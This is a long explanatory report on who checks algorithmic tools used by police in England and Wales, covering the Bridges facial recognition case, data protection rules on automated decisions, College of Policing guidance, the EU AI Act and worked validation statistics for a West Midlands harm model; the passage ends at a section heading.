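# Who is accountable for checking algorithmic decisions in policing: officers, managers and ethics committees

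## What has to be checked, and who is said to check it?

Police forces in England and Wales use software to estimate who is likely to reoffend, match faces against watchlists, forecast where burglaries will happen and, increasingly, transcribe recordings and draft witness statements. Some of the results are wrong, which can send officers to the home of someone who has done nothing or leave a dangerous person unsupervised. The usual reassurance is that the software only advises, and that an officer makes the decision and remains accountable for it.

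Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022), in *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*, looked for who does the checking that reassurance depends on. They found that the responsibility is implied rather than clearly assigned. The practitioner who receives an output is expected to validate or challenge it. Local management (the chief constable, the senior officer in charge of the project, and the force's data and procurement staff) is expected to make sure that the tool works, suits its purpose and is free of bias. In some places, a committee of outside volunteers is expected to scrutinise the ethics of using it. They concluded that often none of these people has the access to data, skill, time and resources needed for due diligence, meaning all the checking that a force should do before and during a tool's use.

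If they are right, a police force can truthfully say that a human remains accountable for every decision even though nobody in the force has established that the tool works.

### Where the claim comes from

Zilka and colleagues surveyed tools rather than the people who use them. They followed the criminal justice process from patrol planning to parole and collected examples at each stage from government websites, published reports, journal and news articles, freedom of information requests and conversations with police officers. Much of their material on how forces justified the tools came from written evidence that the Home Office, the Metropolitan Police, Avon and Somerset Police and others sent to a House of Lords inquiry in 2021. They knew of no complete list of tools and did not claim that theirs was complete. It covers databases, data analysis and risk prediction, including checklists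 that officers fill in by hand, but not facial recognition.

The claim is therefore argued from documents. Nobody tested whether officers would notice a faulty score or counted the statisticians a force employs. The support also differs between parts of the claim.

The argument about officers is that they often cannot verify or challenge an output, and often had no say in whether the force adopted the tool. The most concrete evidence about managers comes from the prison service, which uses a tool that suggests a security category for each prisoner. The governor appoints a manager who must make sure that the process works, that decisions are fair and consistent, and that someone analyses the results for disproportionate effects on protected groups. Zilka and colleagues thought it "unlikely" that local managers are equipped for this. Their judgement is reasonable, but applying it to police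 managers is a further inference. They had some support for that inference, because the Metropolitan Police said in its own evidence that it would welcome expert help with overseeing such systems.

Ethics committees are limited mostly by how they are set up. Their members are volunteers, they only advise, and they often see a project only after the force has put a lot of time and money into it. In their conclusion, Zilka and colleagues describe committees as expected to "scrutinise and approve" tools, but an advisory panel cannot give binding approval. Loose descriptions like this may cause some of the confusion about who checks what.

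Little direct measurement has followed. Sargeant, one of the three who made the 2022 claim, has since reviewed the evidence on AI in civil, family and administrative justice. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) found no evaluation of a deployed UK tool that examined whether human oversight of it was effective. The review did not cover policing, though Sargeant expects the same untested reliance on oversight in criminal justice. The 2022 claim is therefore still closer to a well-motivated hypothesis than to a finding, and each part of it needs its own evidence.

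### Three kinds of check on one reoffending score

"Checking the algorithm" covers at least three different jobs, which are easier to tell apart with an example. Some forces score known offenders on how likely they are to reoffend. West Yorkshire Police use Corvus IOM Case. According to Zilka and colleagues, it draws on intelligence, crimes, arrests and substance misuse, and displays the result as low, medium or high. Avon and Somerset Police have used a score from 0 to 100. An offender manager, an officer who supervises persistent offenders, might open the record of a 24-year-old man and see the word "high".

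Her own job is the **output check**, which means judging whether the result is right for this man. She might notice that one of the arrests on the record was really his brother's, or that the last entry about drugs is older than the treatment he has since finished. She may have met him last week and know that he has a job. But she cannot learn from his case whether a "high" rating is generally reliable. If people with this rating really do have a 70% chance of reoffending, three in ten of them will not reoffend, and the score would not be wrong just because he was one of them. A new offence would not prove the score sound either, since a useless tool will also be right about some people.

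**Tool validation** means finding out whether the tool's ratings can be trusted, and it takes many cases with known outcomes. Someone has to take, say, a thousand people whom the tool scored two years ago, find out which of them went on to offend, and compare that with their ratings. They need to establish how many of the people rated "high" offended, how many of those who offended had been rated "low", and whether the errors are spread evenly between ethnic groups. They also need to check that the tool still works on this force's records, which may differ from those the supplier used to build it. Even a conscientious offender manager could not answer these questions from her own case files.

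Even if the validation goes well, **ethical scrutiny** is still needed to decide whether the police should use the score at all, for what purpose and within what limits. The answer depends largely on what happens to people rated "high", because being offered a place on a drug programme is very different from a police visit at six in the morning. Someone also has to decide whether unproven intelligence reports should count alongside convictions, and whether the man should be able to see the rating and dispute it. Some of these choices are built into the score. The Avon and Somerset score combines the likelihood of a new offence with the harm it would do, so somebody had to decide how a probable shoplifting compares with an improbable stabbing, which outcome data cannot settle.

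A tool can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. An accurate score may serve a purpose that the public would not accept. A committee may endorse a purpose that everyone accepts even though the score is barely better than guessing. An officer may spot a mistaken arrest in one record even though the whole model is skewed.

The checks also depend on each other, and most of all on validation. Without it, the offender manager cannot know how much weight to give a "high" rating against her own impression of the offender. A committee that does not know how many offences the score helps to prevent cannot judge whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. Validation also depends to some extent on the other checks, because nobody can test whether a tool is fit for its purpose until somebody has stated that purpose in a testable form. Avon and Somerset Police told the Lords inquiry that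 their analytics were meant to support more effective decision-making. Zilka and colleagues could not tell whether or how the force measured its success at that, though it did monitor user satisfaction and reported that users were satisfied.

### Doing a check and answering for it

People also tend to confuse responsibility for a check with accountability for it. Here, the person *responsible* for a check is the one whose job is to carry it out. The person *accountable* for it has to explain the result afterwards and take the consequences. Saying that "the officer remains accountable" identifies who will have to answer for a mistake, but not whether anyone looked for it beforehand.

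The person who answers for a decision need not be the person who checks it. A chief constable answers for the work of thousands of people and personally checks almost none of it. This works as long as someone further down has done the check and the chief constable can find out how it went. It becomes a problem when a person has to answer for a check she had no means of doing. If the offender manager acts on a "high" that came from a defective model, she answers for the decision, although she neither chose the model nor had any way to examine it. Zilka and colleagues argue that holding practitioners in general accountable is of little value unless they can effectively verify or challenge what the tool produces. An ethics committee, by contrast, examines the tool but does not answer for what follows, because it had no power to decide.

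Official documents do not always separate responsibility from accountability. *The Policing Protocol Order 2023* (Home Office, 2023), which sets out how police leaders and their overseers should work together, describes the chief constable as "responsible to the public and accountable to the PCC" (the local police and crime commissioner). Both terms here concern the people to whom a chief constable owes something, so the phrase does not settle who in the force should test software.

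### Who is who in England and Wales

Each of the 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales is led by a chief constable, who has direction and control over all its officers and staff. The chief constable is therefore responsible for deciding who in the force, if anyone, validates a tool. Under the Home Office protocol, chief constables are accountable to the law for how they use police powers, and to the PCC for running an efficient and effective force.

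The PCC is an elected official who sets the force's budget and strategic objectives, appoints the chief constable and can remove them after a set procedure. The PCC must not restrict the force's operational independence. In practice, a commissioner should be able to ask why the force bought a reoffending score and what evidence it has that the score works, but not to tell an offender manager how to treat a particular result. In London, the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime does the commissioner's job for the Metropolitan Police, and the City of London force has its own police authority. Some mayors elsewhere also hold a commissioner's powers.

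At national level, the College of Policing is the profession's body for standards and training, and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) is where chief constables coordinate. Since June 2026 the College has also hosted PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million of Home Office money over three years. PoliceAI is meant to bring AI to all 43 forces, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026). The trade association techUK lists plenty of guidance, including an NPCC covenant on AI, a responsible AI checklist and professional practice documents on data ethics and data-driven technology. But *Fragmented Futures*, a paper from a project that maps these tools, points out that each force keeps its operational autonomy, so standards of oversight vary. Forces that buy the same product may each have to validate it, or each assume that another force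 already has.

The government wants to change much of this. Its January 2026 white paper proposed abolishing PCCs from 2028, reducing the number of forces and merging the College into a new National Police Service. For now, the existing structure remains. In mid-November 2026, the journalist Danny Shaw saw no prospect yet of the legislation that force mergers would need (*Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform*, 2026). Two days later, the Home Secretary still referred to 43 police headquarters (Home Office, *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime*, 2026).

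### How much there is to check

The best count of tools comes from PROBabLE Futures, a four-year research project led by Northumbria University. By June 2026 it had identified 70 AI tools across the criminal justice system of England and Wales. Of these, 27 were live, around 34 were in trials or pilots, and 52% came from commercial vendors, according to Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026). Statewatch's *England and Wales*, an article by a civil liberties group, gives a slightly different breakdown, with 27 tools in use, 27 that agencies had tested in trials, and the rest experimental or of unknown status. The figure of 34 presumably includes some of the experimental tools. PROBabLE Futures also concluded from interviews that human review of AI outputs often exists in name only.

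These figures cover prisons, probation and prosecutors as well as the police, although most of the activity is in policing. An interim report on the mapping, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025), listed 58 tools. Of these, 44 had a use in community policing and offender management, two at the charging stage and none in sentencing, though one tool can appear at several stages. The rise from 58 to 70 in about six months does not measure growth, because the researchers were adding tools as they learned of them. They relied on public sources and a small number of interviews, which by the interim report had reached officers in only seven forces, so 70 is a minimum. The total also counts each product once, even if twenty forces use it, and does not show how many people it affects.

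The difference between Zilka and colleagues' 2022 survey and Taka and colleagues' 2026 count doesn't show a trend, because the two used different criteria. Taka and colleagues included only tools that learn from data, which excludes the paper checklists and plain databases in the 2022 survey, and they included facial recognition. Corvus, the West Yorkshire reoffending system, is in both.

Scores of that kind are now a minority of the tools. Statewatch reports that 19 of the 70 combine inputs to enrich or predict, the category that includes reoffending scores, while 28 can generate new content such as a summary or a draft statement. The three checks also apply to a draft statement, but the officer's part changes because she can compare the draft with the recording of what the witness said, if she has time. She has no such record for checking a prediction of what the 24-year-old will do next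 year.

The share of commercial products affects what managers can do. Taka and colleagues suggest that forces often turn to outside suppliers because a single force may lack the resources and specialist skills to build, host, maintain and evaluate software. A force that buys a tool doesn't have to build or host it, but the same staff still have to find out whether it works, and they are now evaluating someone else's product. The Metropolitan Police told the Lords inquiry that vendors were reluctant to share enough information for this evaluation, on grounds of commercial confidentiality.

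## Whom does the law hold responsible?

A police force must still evaluate a tool when commercial confidentiality makes that harder. The leading authority for this in England and Wales is the Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The case concerned facial recognition, but its reasoning applies to any tool that might treat one group of people worse than another.

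### The Bridges case

South Wales Police had been trying out live facial recognition. Cameras on a van or a pole filmed everyone in range. The software turned each face into a set of measurements, compared them with those of the 400 to 800 people on a typical watchlist, and raised an alert when the similarity passed a set threshold. The police officer operating the system then looked at the two pictures. If the operator believed they showed the same person, officers nearby could speak to that person or, where they had the power, arrest them. The force used the system on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces.

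Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said that he had twice been within range of the police's facial recognition cameras, once in a shopping street before Christmas 2017 and once outside a defence exhibition the following March. In the shopping street the software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. Bridges objected to the scanning itself and to how the force had introduced it. He did not complain that the software had mistaken him for somebody else.

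He lost in the Divisional Court in 2019 but won on appeal on three of his five grounds. Two concerned privacy. The force's rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras, and its data protection assessment was defective as a result. The third concerned the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality. The duty grew out of the 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence and its finding of institutional racism.

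The equality duty governs how a public body reaches a decision, so a body can breach it even if the decision turns out to be harmless. Bridges therefore did not have to prove that the software was biased, and he did not do so. The Divisional Court had thought his claim failed without that proof, since nobody had given the force any particular reason to suspect bias. The Court of Appeal said this reasoning was backwards, because the duty exists to stop an authority overlooking something it ought to have found out.

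### What the force offered as proof

South Wales Police relied partly on the operator. An alert led to a stop only if two people, at least one of them a police officer, had decided to act on it. The Divisional Court had called this an important failsafe, but the Court of Appeal did not accept it as an answer. People also make mistakes, and judges have long had to warn juries how easily witnesses misidentify strangers. More fundamentally, the complaint was that the force had not established whether its software was biased, which an operator cannot do by comparing two pictures.

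Police Constable Dominic Edgell had reviewed the force's 290 alerts from about a year of deployments and found that 82 were correct and 208 were false. People he classed as "white north European" accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones. He concluded that he had seen no bias based on ethnicity or gender.

These figures cannot support that conclusion, because they cover only the people who set off an alert. About three of the 208 false alerts involved somebody from another ethnic group. Suppose the cameras had scanned 100,000 people. If 1,500 of them came from other ethnic groups, three false alerts would be about the same rate as for everyone else, but if only 300 did, the rate would be about five times as high. Edgell could not know how many people from other ethnic groups were scanned, because the system immediately deleted the facial data of everyone it did not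 match.

That deletion was a privacy safeguard, and the court accepted that it made the missing information impossible to get. But the force still had to investigate, because the software might have a built-in bias, which the court said "needs to be tested". The judges did not say how, though a force can, for example, run the software on volunteers whose identity and ethnicity it already knows.

Edgell's figures for men and women were less reassuring, even at face value. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, against 66% for men. He said that many of the false alerts for women matched two people on the watchlists whose faces were so generic that the software kept matching them to passers-by. (The supplier calls such a person a "lamb".) That may fully explain the gap, but it could also mean that the software was worse at telling women apart, or only that few of the women on the watchlists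 happened to walk past. The court did not try to decide between these explanations, and noted that Edgell was not an expert in the technical side of the software.

Paul Roberts, a manager at the company that sold the software, said in a statement that its developers had trained it on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnicities. He could not release the exact make-up of the training data because it was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, answered that without those details neither he nor the force could tell whether the software was biased. The court declined to choose between the two men, but noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement in response to the lawsuit, not when it was deciding whether to use the software.

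In paragraph 199 of the judgment, the court concluded that South Wales Police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex. The manufacturer's wish for secrecy might be understandable, but it "does not enable a public authority to discharge its own, non-delegable, duty".

### Why the force cannot pass the duty on

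The non-delegable duty falls on the public authority, which for a police force means the chief constable. Paragraph 199 expressly allows for independent verification, so a university or a laboratory can do the testing. But the authority cannot treat somebody else's assurance as the end of its own inquiry, and if it lacks the information it needs, it has to get it.

A supplier's assurance is not enough, because the supplier does not decide to use the tool on the public and has an interest in the answer. An officer's review of each alert is not enough either, partly because the authority must consider equality before it adopts a policy as well as during its use, and the officer's review starts only once the cameras are running. The officer also sees one alert at a time, so she could correctly reject every false match without noticing that most of them were of women.

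*Bridges* did not involve an ethics committee, but the same principles suggest that a chief constable could not rely solely on evidence that a committee was satisfied, since this would show only that someone else had considered equality. A committee can raise questions, comment on the evidence and tell a force which groups it should consult, but the law requires the decision-maker to consider equality rigorously before deciding how to weigh it against other aims.

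People who cite the judgment often leave out its limits. The duty requires only reasonable steps. The court set no accuracy standard and named no test. It granted a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, which was the only remedy the parties asked for. The sentence most often taken as an instruction to other forces, about making sure that "everything reasonable which could be done had been done", begins with "We would hope". It still carries weight because, after this ruling, any chief constable who repeated what South Wales did could expect to lose in the same way. Calling the project a trial would not help. The Divisional Court had been more forgiving because South Wales was running a trial, but the Court of Appeal thought that a trial, if anything, made it more important to gather the information.

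### The equality duty since 2020

Forces now collect more evidence than South Wales had, though some of it still comes through the supplier. In an equality assessment of its facial recognition, Essex Police (2026) listed a study by the US Department of Homeland Security that the supplier had provided during procurement "in support of PSED evidence" (PSED is the equality duty). It also listed later work from outside the company, including controlled tests by Cambridge University. Kent Police (2026) listed much the same material, including an internal review of the same false alert on 19 October 2024. Sharing evidence is sensible, and *Bridges* does not forbid it, but Kent must still satisfy itself that the results hold for the way it uses the software.

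Events in Essex show why evidence gathered at the time of purchase is not enough. The supplier's material did not stop the force from deploying facial recognition cameras, but a later study led it to pause their use for a time. Before the pause, the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained an earlier version of the force's assessment through a freedom of information request and shared it with Computer Weekly. The group said the document showed that the force had probably failed to meet the equality duty. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, reported that the later study had found the cameras significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. The public learned of the pause from an audit by the data protection regulator, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial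 recognition follow Essex Police pause*. By March 2026 the force had revised its policies and updated the software, and was preparing to resume deployments, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026). No court has ruled on whether Essex met the duty.

The High Court considered police facial recognition again in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The claimants argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy gave officers too much discretion. One of them, Shaun Thompson, had been stopped near London Bridge after the software matched him to a picture of his brother. They lost because the policy had clear criteria on people and places, which South Wales Police's policy had lacked. They brought no claim under the equality duty. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*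 (Page, 2026) calls this a missed opportunity. Thompson has said he intends to appeal. For now, a force can cite the case to show that a well-drafted policy is lawful, but the case does not change what *Bridges* decided about testing for bias.

### When does a decision count as a human one?

The equality duty applies to the tool as a whole. Data protection law depends more on what the individual officer does, because some of its safeguards apply only if no human was properly involved in a decision. The rules for policing are in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. They bind the "controller", the body that decides how to use the data, which in a police force is normally the chief constable.

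Until recently the starting point was a ban. Under the original *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018), a controller could not take a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that section with four new ones, sections 50A to 50D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The regulator's own summary, the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), tells police forces that they may now make significant automated decisions "in more circumstances", provided that they keep appropriate safeguards. (The ICO is the Information Commissioner's Office. The new Information Commission took over its functions on 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).)

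The new sections work like this:

- A decision is **significant** if it has an adverse legal effect on someone, or a similarly significant adverse effect.
- It is **based solely on automated processing** if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict things about a person.
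- If a decision meets both tests, the force must tell the person about it and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.
- If it also relies even partly on sensitive processing, the old ban survives. The force needs the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. Sensitive processing covers data on race, health and political opinions, among other things, and the use of biometric data to identify people, so it includes facial recognition.

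However, a force can leave out the safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect public security. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, so the human check may come after the decision has taken effect.

In the earlier example, the offender manager's screen shows "high" for a 24-year-old man. If she weighs the rating against what she knows before deciding to arrange a home visit, the decision is hers and none of these safeguards applies. If she arranges a visit for everyone marked "high" without further thought, the decision is arguably automated. If so, and if the visit is serious enough to count as significant, the man would be entitled to hear about the decision and contest it, unless the investigation exception applied. The rating might also fall under the surviving ban, because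 it draws on records of substance misuse, which may count as health data.

This gives a police force a legal reason, as well as a presentational one, to insist that an officer always decides. The more meaningful the officer's involvement, the fewer rights the person affected has under these sections. That is fair if the officer really can correct the algorithm's mistakes, but otherwise the person loses the safeguards and gets nothing in return.

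Much therefore depends on the word "meaningful", which the Act does not define. The Home Secretary or another Secretary of State can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, with Parliament's approval. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, its guidance for law enforcement, rules out a "token review". Whoever intervenes must analyse the decision carefully, consider all the available input and output data, and have the authority and competence to change the result. But this guidance still describes the old ban, and the ICO has marked it as under review.

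The ICO's consultation draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives a fuller account. Under this draft, a reviewer should look at the decision early enough to affect it, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Spot checks are not enough, because these requirements apply to every decision about a person, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

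The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), covers the general data protection regime and refers police forces to the law enforcement guide instead. It therefore applies to policing only by analogy, but the analogy is close because the two regimes define a solely automated decision in almost the same words. The guidance will also inform a statutory code that the ICO plans on AI and automated decisions.

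If a court did apply the draft's standard to policing, the training criterion would be the hardest to meet. An offender manager can understand a score's limitations only if somebody has measured them, so a force that has never validated its tool would struggle to show that any officer was meaningfully involved in using it, however conscientious she was.

### What the College of Policing recommends

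None of these laws mentions ethics committees, which appear instead in professional guidance, chiefly the College of Policing's *The governance and risk assessment process of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The College says no force should deploy AI without some ethical scrutiny. If a risk assessment indicates a high risk of harm to people's rights, the College "strongly" encourages an independent committee with an independent chair, which the police and crime commissioner's office should convene and manage. For lower risks, a forum separate from the project's board is enough.

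The College of Policing is clearer than most that the chief constable decides whether to deploy a tool. Scrutiny "is advisory", but the chief constable should consider it before deciding. The force should record the advice and how it affected the final decision. It should also tell the commissioner's office before it deploys any AI tool, whatever the risk. If the government goes ahead with abolishing commissioners in 2028, another body will need to take over this role.

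The College's governance guidance has little legal force. Parliament has given more to some other documents, such as the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which the *Bridges* judgment describes. Chief constables must by statute have regard to that code, and a court can take a failure to do so into account, although a breach does not by itself make anyone liable. The version in force at the time called for facial recognition to be "suitably validated" but did not specify by whom. The College can also issue statutory codes with the Home Secretary's approval, but its governance guidance is not one of them. A chief constable who ignored the guidance for no good reason might find that hard to defend in a judicial review, but would not have broken the law by that alone.

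### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility more explicitly than any British law, though it does not bind British police. It separates the "provider", who develops a system, from the "deployer", who uses it. Its list of high-risk uses includes remote facial recognition and many tools that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing where it would be disproportionate. Article 26 obliges the deployer to assign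 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In effect, a force that assigns an untrained officer to check a score is itself at fault, whatever the officer does. British law supports a similar conclusion only by inference from the word "meaningful".

Article 27 comes closer to requiring ethical scrutiny. Before first using most high-risk systems, a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or one made by the provider. Testing for accuracy is mainly the provider's job, whereas in *Bridges* the police could not simply rely on the supplier's assurances.

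The Act's bans on predicting crime based solely on profiling a person, and on most live facial recognition by police in public places, have applied since February 2025. Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk duties just described were to start on 2 August 2026, though some public-sector systems already in use had until August 2030. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for listed uses, including policing, to December 2027 at the latest. The 2024 text alone is therefore not enough to establish whether the duties bind a particular force today.

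### American laws on AI-drafted reports

Some American states have passed much narrower laws, which cover software that drafts police reports, often from body camera audio. Utah's Senate Bill 180, passed in 2025, requires a report written partly or wholly by generative AI to carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read it and checked it for accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, also requires reports to disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to verify that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. California police agencies must keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings it drew on.

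Certification makes more sense for a report than for a reoffending score, because the officer was usually at the scene and can compare the draft with her memory and the recording. But her signature doesn't show how carefully she read the draft. California's rule on keeping drafts is more useful, because a defence lawyer who obtains both versions can see what, if anything, the officer changed. Neither law requires the agency to find out how often the software makes mistakes.

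### Who has which job

The table sets these regimes against the three checks.

| Regime | Output check | Tool validation | Ethical scrutiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equality duty, after *Bridges* | Not assigned; an officer's review cannot satisfy the duty | The chief constable, for bias only | The chief constable, for effects on equality only |
| Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 | Whoever takes the decision, if it is to count as a human one | Not expressly assigned | The controller, through a data protection impact assessment where the risk is high |
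| College of Policing governance guidance | Not assigned | Not assigned, though the force should record key facts about the data and model | A committee or forum advises and the chief constable decides |
| EU AI Act | People whom the deployer chooses, trains and supports | Mainly the provider; the deployer monitors the tool in use | The deployer, through a fundamental rights assessment |
| Utah and California | The officer who signs the report | Not assigned | Not assigned |

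Only the American laws assign a check to an identifiable individual, and that check requires the least from the organisation. No law assigns validation to anyone more specific than an office-holder or a company. A chief constable in England or Wales who wants to comply with *Bridges* must therefore choose someone to do the testing, or to commission it and understand the results. The equality duty, Part 3 and the College's governance guidance do not specify who that should be.

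## What would a proper check of a tool involve?

The College of Policing does name a tester elsewhere, in its professional standards on data-driven technology. Under the College's *Evolve* (2025), the project lead should carry out a "formal validation" before a force deploys a tool. A force that buys a tool should always retest it on its own operational data, because trusting the supplier's data is "not sufficient". The College's companion guide for project leads, *Building AI-enabled tools and systems*, gives practical advice but creates no new obligations.

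To check a tool properly, somebody has to define what it predicts, check the records, test it on unseen cases, choose a threshold, compare its errors between groups, try it with its users and monitor it after launch. A West Midlands Police model is a good example of what these checks can reveal, because the force published its results for the ethics committee reviewing the project. The model estimated the probability that a known offender would become "high harm" within two years. Offender managers saw this estimate on a dashboard, next to a separate harm score that summed up each person's offending so far.

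### Defining the outcome

A prediction can be checked only if it specifies an event and a deadline. Police officers often grade domestic abuse cases with a 27-question checklist called DASH, which specifies neither. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police's *DARAT*, an official transparency record, describes a statistical model that the two forces were developing to supplement DASH. The model was designed to predict whether the victim or suspect would be involved in another reported domestic incident within a year, and whether that incident would be on a list of the most serious offences. By that definition, DASH had put only 46.83% of cases in the right risk grade (standard, medium or high), and an early version of the model did about 20 percentage points better. The comparison favours the model because its developers built it around that definition, but they could not have compared the two without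 one.

The West Midlands model set a deadline for its prediction but used a less reliable measure of the outcome. "High harm" appears to mean a high position on the force's own harm score, which draws on intelligence reports as well as crimes. A person could therefore become "high harm" partly because officers had filed more reports about them.

The project lead also needs a baseline, because the College of Policing's *Embed* says testing should show that a tool works better than existing approaches or does something new. *RUDI* (Sayer, Polajnar and Spence, 2025) reports, for example, that an evaluation of Durham Constabulary's reoffending model found it only marginally better than custody sergeants at predicting which people were medium risk.

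This first step needs little data, but it requires operational officers, a statistician and a lawyer to work together. Sayer and colleagues helped one force plan a model for ranking high-harm suspects, and the team met eight times in four months just to develop the business case.

### Checking the records

DARAT's developers needed six years of records: three years of incidents, the two years before that for each person's history, and the year after to see what happened. They spent most of their development time understanding and cleaning this data. Some people appeared under several identity numbers, so the model could miss part of their history. Others lived outside the area, so any later offences would be in another force's system.

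West Midlands offender managers found people on their lists who were in prison or dead, because the force's data team had no access to prison records. An officer who recognised the names could explain this faster than any statistical test. An analyst checking a tool therefore needs help from people who know how officers fill in the records, and the check can easily take months.

### Testing on unseen cases

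A model can do well on the cases that its developers used to build it simply because it has fitted the quirks of those cases. The tester therefore holds some cases back, runs the model on them and compares its predictions with what happened. Testing on the most recent cases is harder than testing on a random selection, because it is closer to how the force will use the model.

Four measures summarise the result. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right. Sensitivity, which the College calls recall, is the share of true cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases. West Midlands Police's *Internal Evaluation of the RFSDi Harm Score* (2022) gives these figures:

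| Test | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original test | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.997 | 0.96 |
| September 2021 to April 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| People who newly became high harm, autumn 2021 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.005 |
| Rebuilt model, early results | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The second row is enough to work out how common high harm was among the people scored, known as the base rate:

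base rate = precision × (1 − specificity) ÷ [precision × (1 − specificity) + sensitivity × (1 − precision)]

= 0.38 × 0.07 ÷ (0.38 × 0.07 + 0.75 × 0.62) = 0.054, or 5.4%

Among 1,000 offenders, about 54 were high harm. The model flagged 41 of them (75%) and missed 13. It also flagged 66 of the other 946 (7%), so 41 of its 107 flags were correct.

The model was still right about 921 people in 1,000, because it correctly did not flag 880 people. But a tool that never flagged anybody would have been right about 946, so it would have been useless despite an accuracy of nearly 95%. This is why the College of Policing's *Validation and verification* tells forces not to use accuracy for tools of this kind. It recommends precision and recall, which the College's *Precision and recall* (2025) combines into one score: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For the West Midlands model, that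 score fell from 0.83 in the original test to 0.50 in use, while accuracy fell only from 0.97 to 0.92.

The force commented that most measures had stayed similar and only precision had fallen considerably. But precision fell because specificity dropped from 0.997 to 0.93. At the same base rate, this seemingly small drop raises the number of false flags from 3 to 66 per 1,000 people.

Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* that if precision stayed this low, the force should perhaps use the model only to identify people unlikely to become high harm. That would be safer, but the gain is modest. Someone the model did not flag had about a 1.5% chance of being high harm, compared with 5.4% for offenders in general.

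The second row also makes the model look better than it was, because it counts everyone classed as high harm, when the force mainly wanted to know who would *become* high harm. When its analysts looked only at those people, about one flag in 200 had been correct. They pointed out, reasonably, that this was hardly a fair test, since only 345 people had become high harm in the few months they examined and the model was predicting two years ahead. But even if people had kept becoming high harm at that rate for the full two years, and the model had flagged the same share of them, its precision would still have been only about 5%.

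The rebuilt model's figures look excellent but are inconsistent with each other. With its reported sensitivity and specificity, a precision of 0.98 is possible only if about half the people in the test were high harm, and accuracy would then be about 0.90, not 0.95. The force may have averaged several runs, which could explain the inconsistency. With a base rate of 5.4%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 0.70. Checking this takes ten minutes with a calculator, but it requires knowing that precision depends on the base rate.

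### Choosing the threshold

The West Midlands model produced a probability, and the force treated anything above 0.6 as a prediction of high harm. A higher threshold would mean fewer false flags and more missed cases.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the probabilities are reliable, it makes sense to flag someone when the probability exceeds C ÷ (C + M), where C is the harm done by a false flag and M is the harm done by a missed case. A threshold of 0.6 therefore implies that a false flag is one and a half times as bad as a missed case. West Midlands Police (2022) said in its data protection assessment that it had deliberately favoured specificity to limit false positives. It also argued that being flagged would do people little harm, since offender managers would offer them help such as training and housing. If so, the threshold should probably have been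 lower. If a flag might instead lead to closer policing, it made sense to limit false positives, but not to claim that being flagged would do little harm.

The results also cast doubt on the probabilities. If everyone above the threshold had at least a 60% chance of being high harm, at least 60% of the flags should have been correct. Only 38% were, although a few more might have proved correct later in the two years.

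An analyst can quickly tabulate a tool's errors at different thresholds, but a senior officer should choose between them, because the choice involves deciding how many unnecessary interventions are worth one prevented stabbing. The College advises forces to weigh the consequences of errors in context. It suggests tolerating very few missed cases where someone could die, and more false alarms where the only result is extra anti-burglary leaflets.

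### Comparing groups

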